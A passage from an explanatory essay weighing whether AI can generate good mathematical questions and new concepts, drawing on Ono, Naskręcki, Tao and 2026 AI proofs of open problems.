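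Ono made a related argument at the Berkeley meeting. He thought mathematicians would never be obsolete, "because an AI doesn't know how to generate good questions". He meant questions that drive a theory, which he said usually come from humility. A mathematician who cannot solve the problem she cares about asks a smaller question that might help her understand it, and she may need 30 such questions over 20 or 30 years. She also makes leaps of faith, which Ono compared to the "hallucinations" of language models. Nine out of ten of these leaps may lead nowhere, so she has to recognise which are worth pursuing, and he thought AI was not always good at this.

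A problem writer does much of that work before the model starts. The writer has chosen the question and, in FrontierMath, knows that it has an answer. Nearly perfect Tier 4 scores therefore do not refute Ono. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes results do not refute him either, because people had chosen both questions long before.

The results of 2026 weaken the claim that AI can contribute only routine work. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers, with solutions to over 300 important open problems. Geekweek Interia's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that many of them combine ideas from distant branches of mathematics, drawing on more knowledge than any one person has. That fits Naskręcki's description of AI as brilliant at combinations and contradicts his earlier remark that machines could not connect seemingly unrelated concepts.

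An AI solution can also lead to new questions. After GPT-5.4 Pro proved Will Brian and Paul Larson's conjecture in March 2026, Epoch AI reported that Brian planned to write up the proof, possibly with further work prompted by the model's ideas. He had judged beforehand that a solution would be fairly likely to generate new questions. A person would still choose which questions to pursue, but the model would have helped suggest them. Before Tier 4 existed, patterns found by computers gave Ono and his colleagues the first hints of a theorem about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum. They proved that infinitely many expressions from the theory of partitions detect the prime numbers.

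Combining ideas is also hard to separate from inventing them. Ono had looked back at his own discoveries and wondered whether his moments of inspiration came from accumulating enough connections, much as a neural network does. He still considered this creative. If he is right about himself, an AI that is brilliant at combining ideas may not need any other ability to produce new concepts, and the limit Naskręcki described was a matter of degree.

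Other mathematicians base their case for a human role on the purpose of mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs were always by-products of the work, and that its real product is human understanding. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) draws a similar view from the American mathematician William Thurston, who thought mathematics depended on creating and communicating understanding. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what research should aim for. These positions concern what people should value, so further proofs by AI cannot refute them. They also offer mathematicians less protection than Naskręcki's 2025 claim did, because an AI that invents concepts could leave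 people little to discover, even if they still had plenty to understand.

By November, Naskręcki no longer described new ideas as the last human domain. He expected AI models at least to contribute to more and more discoveries, and probably to make them entirely on their own before long, though he gave no date this time. Neither of the autumn's two famous proofs would count as a discovery made entirely by AI, because OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between the agents and Alpöge worked with Claude throughout.
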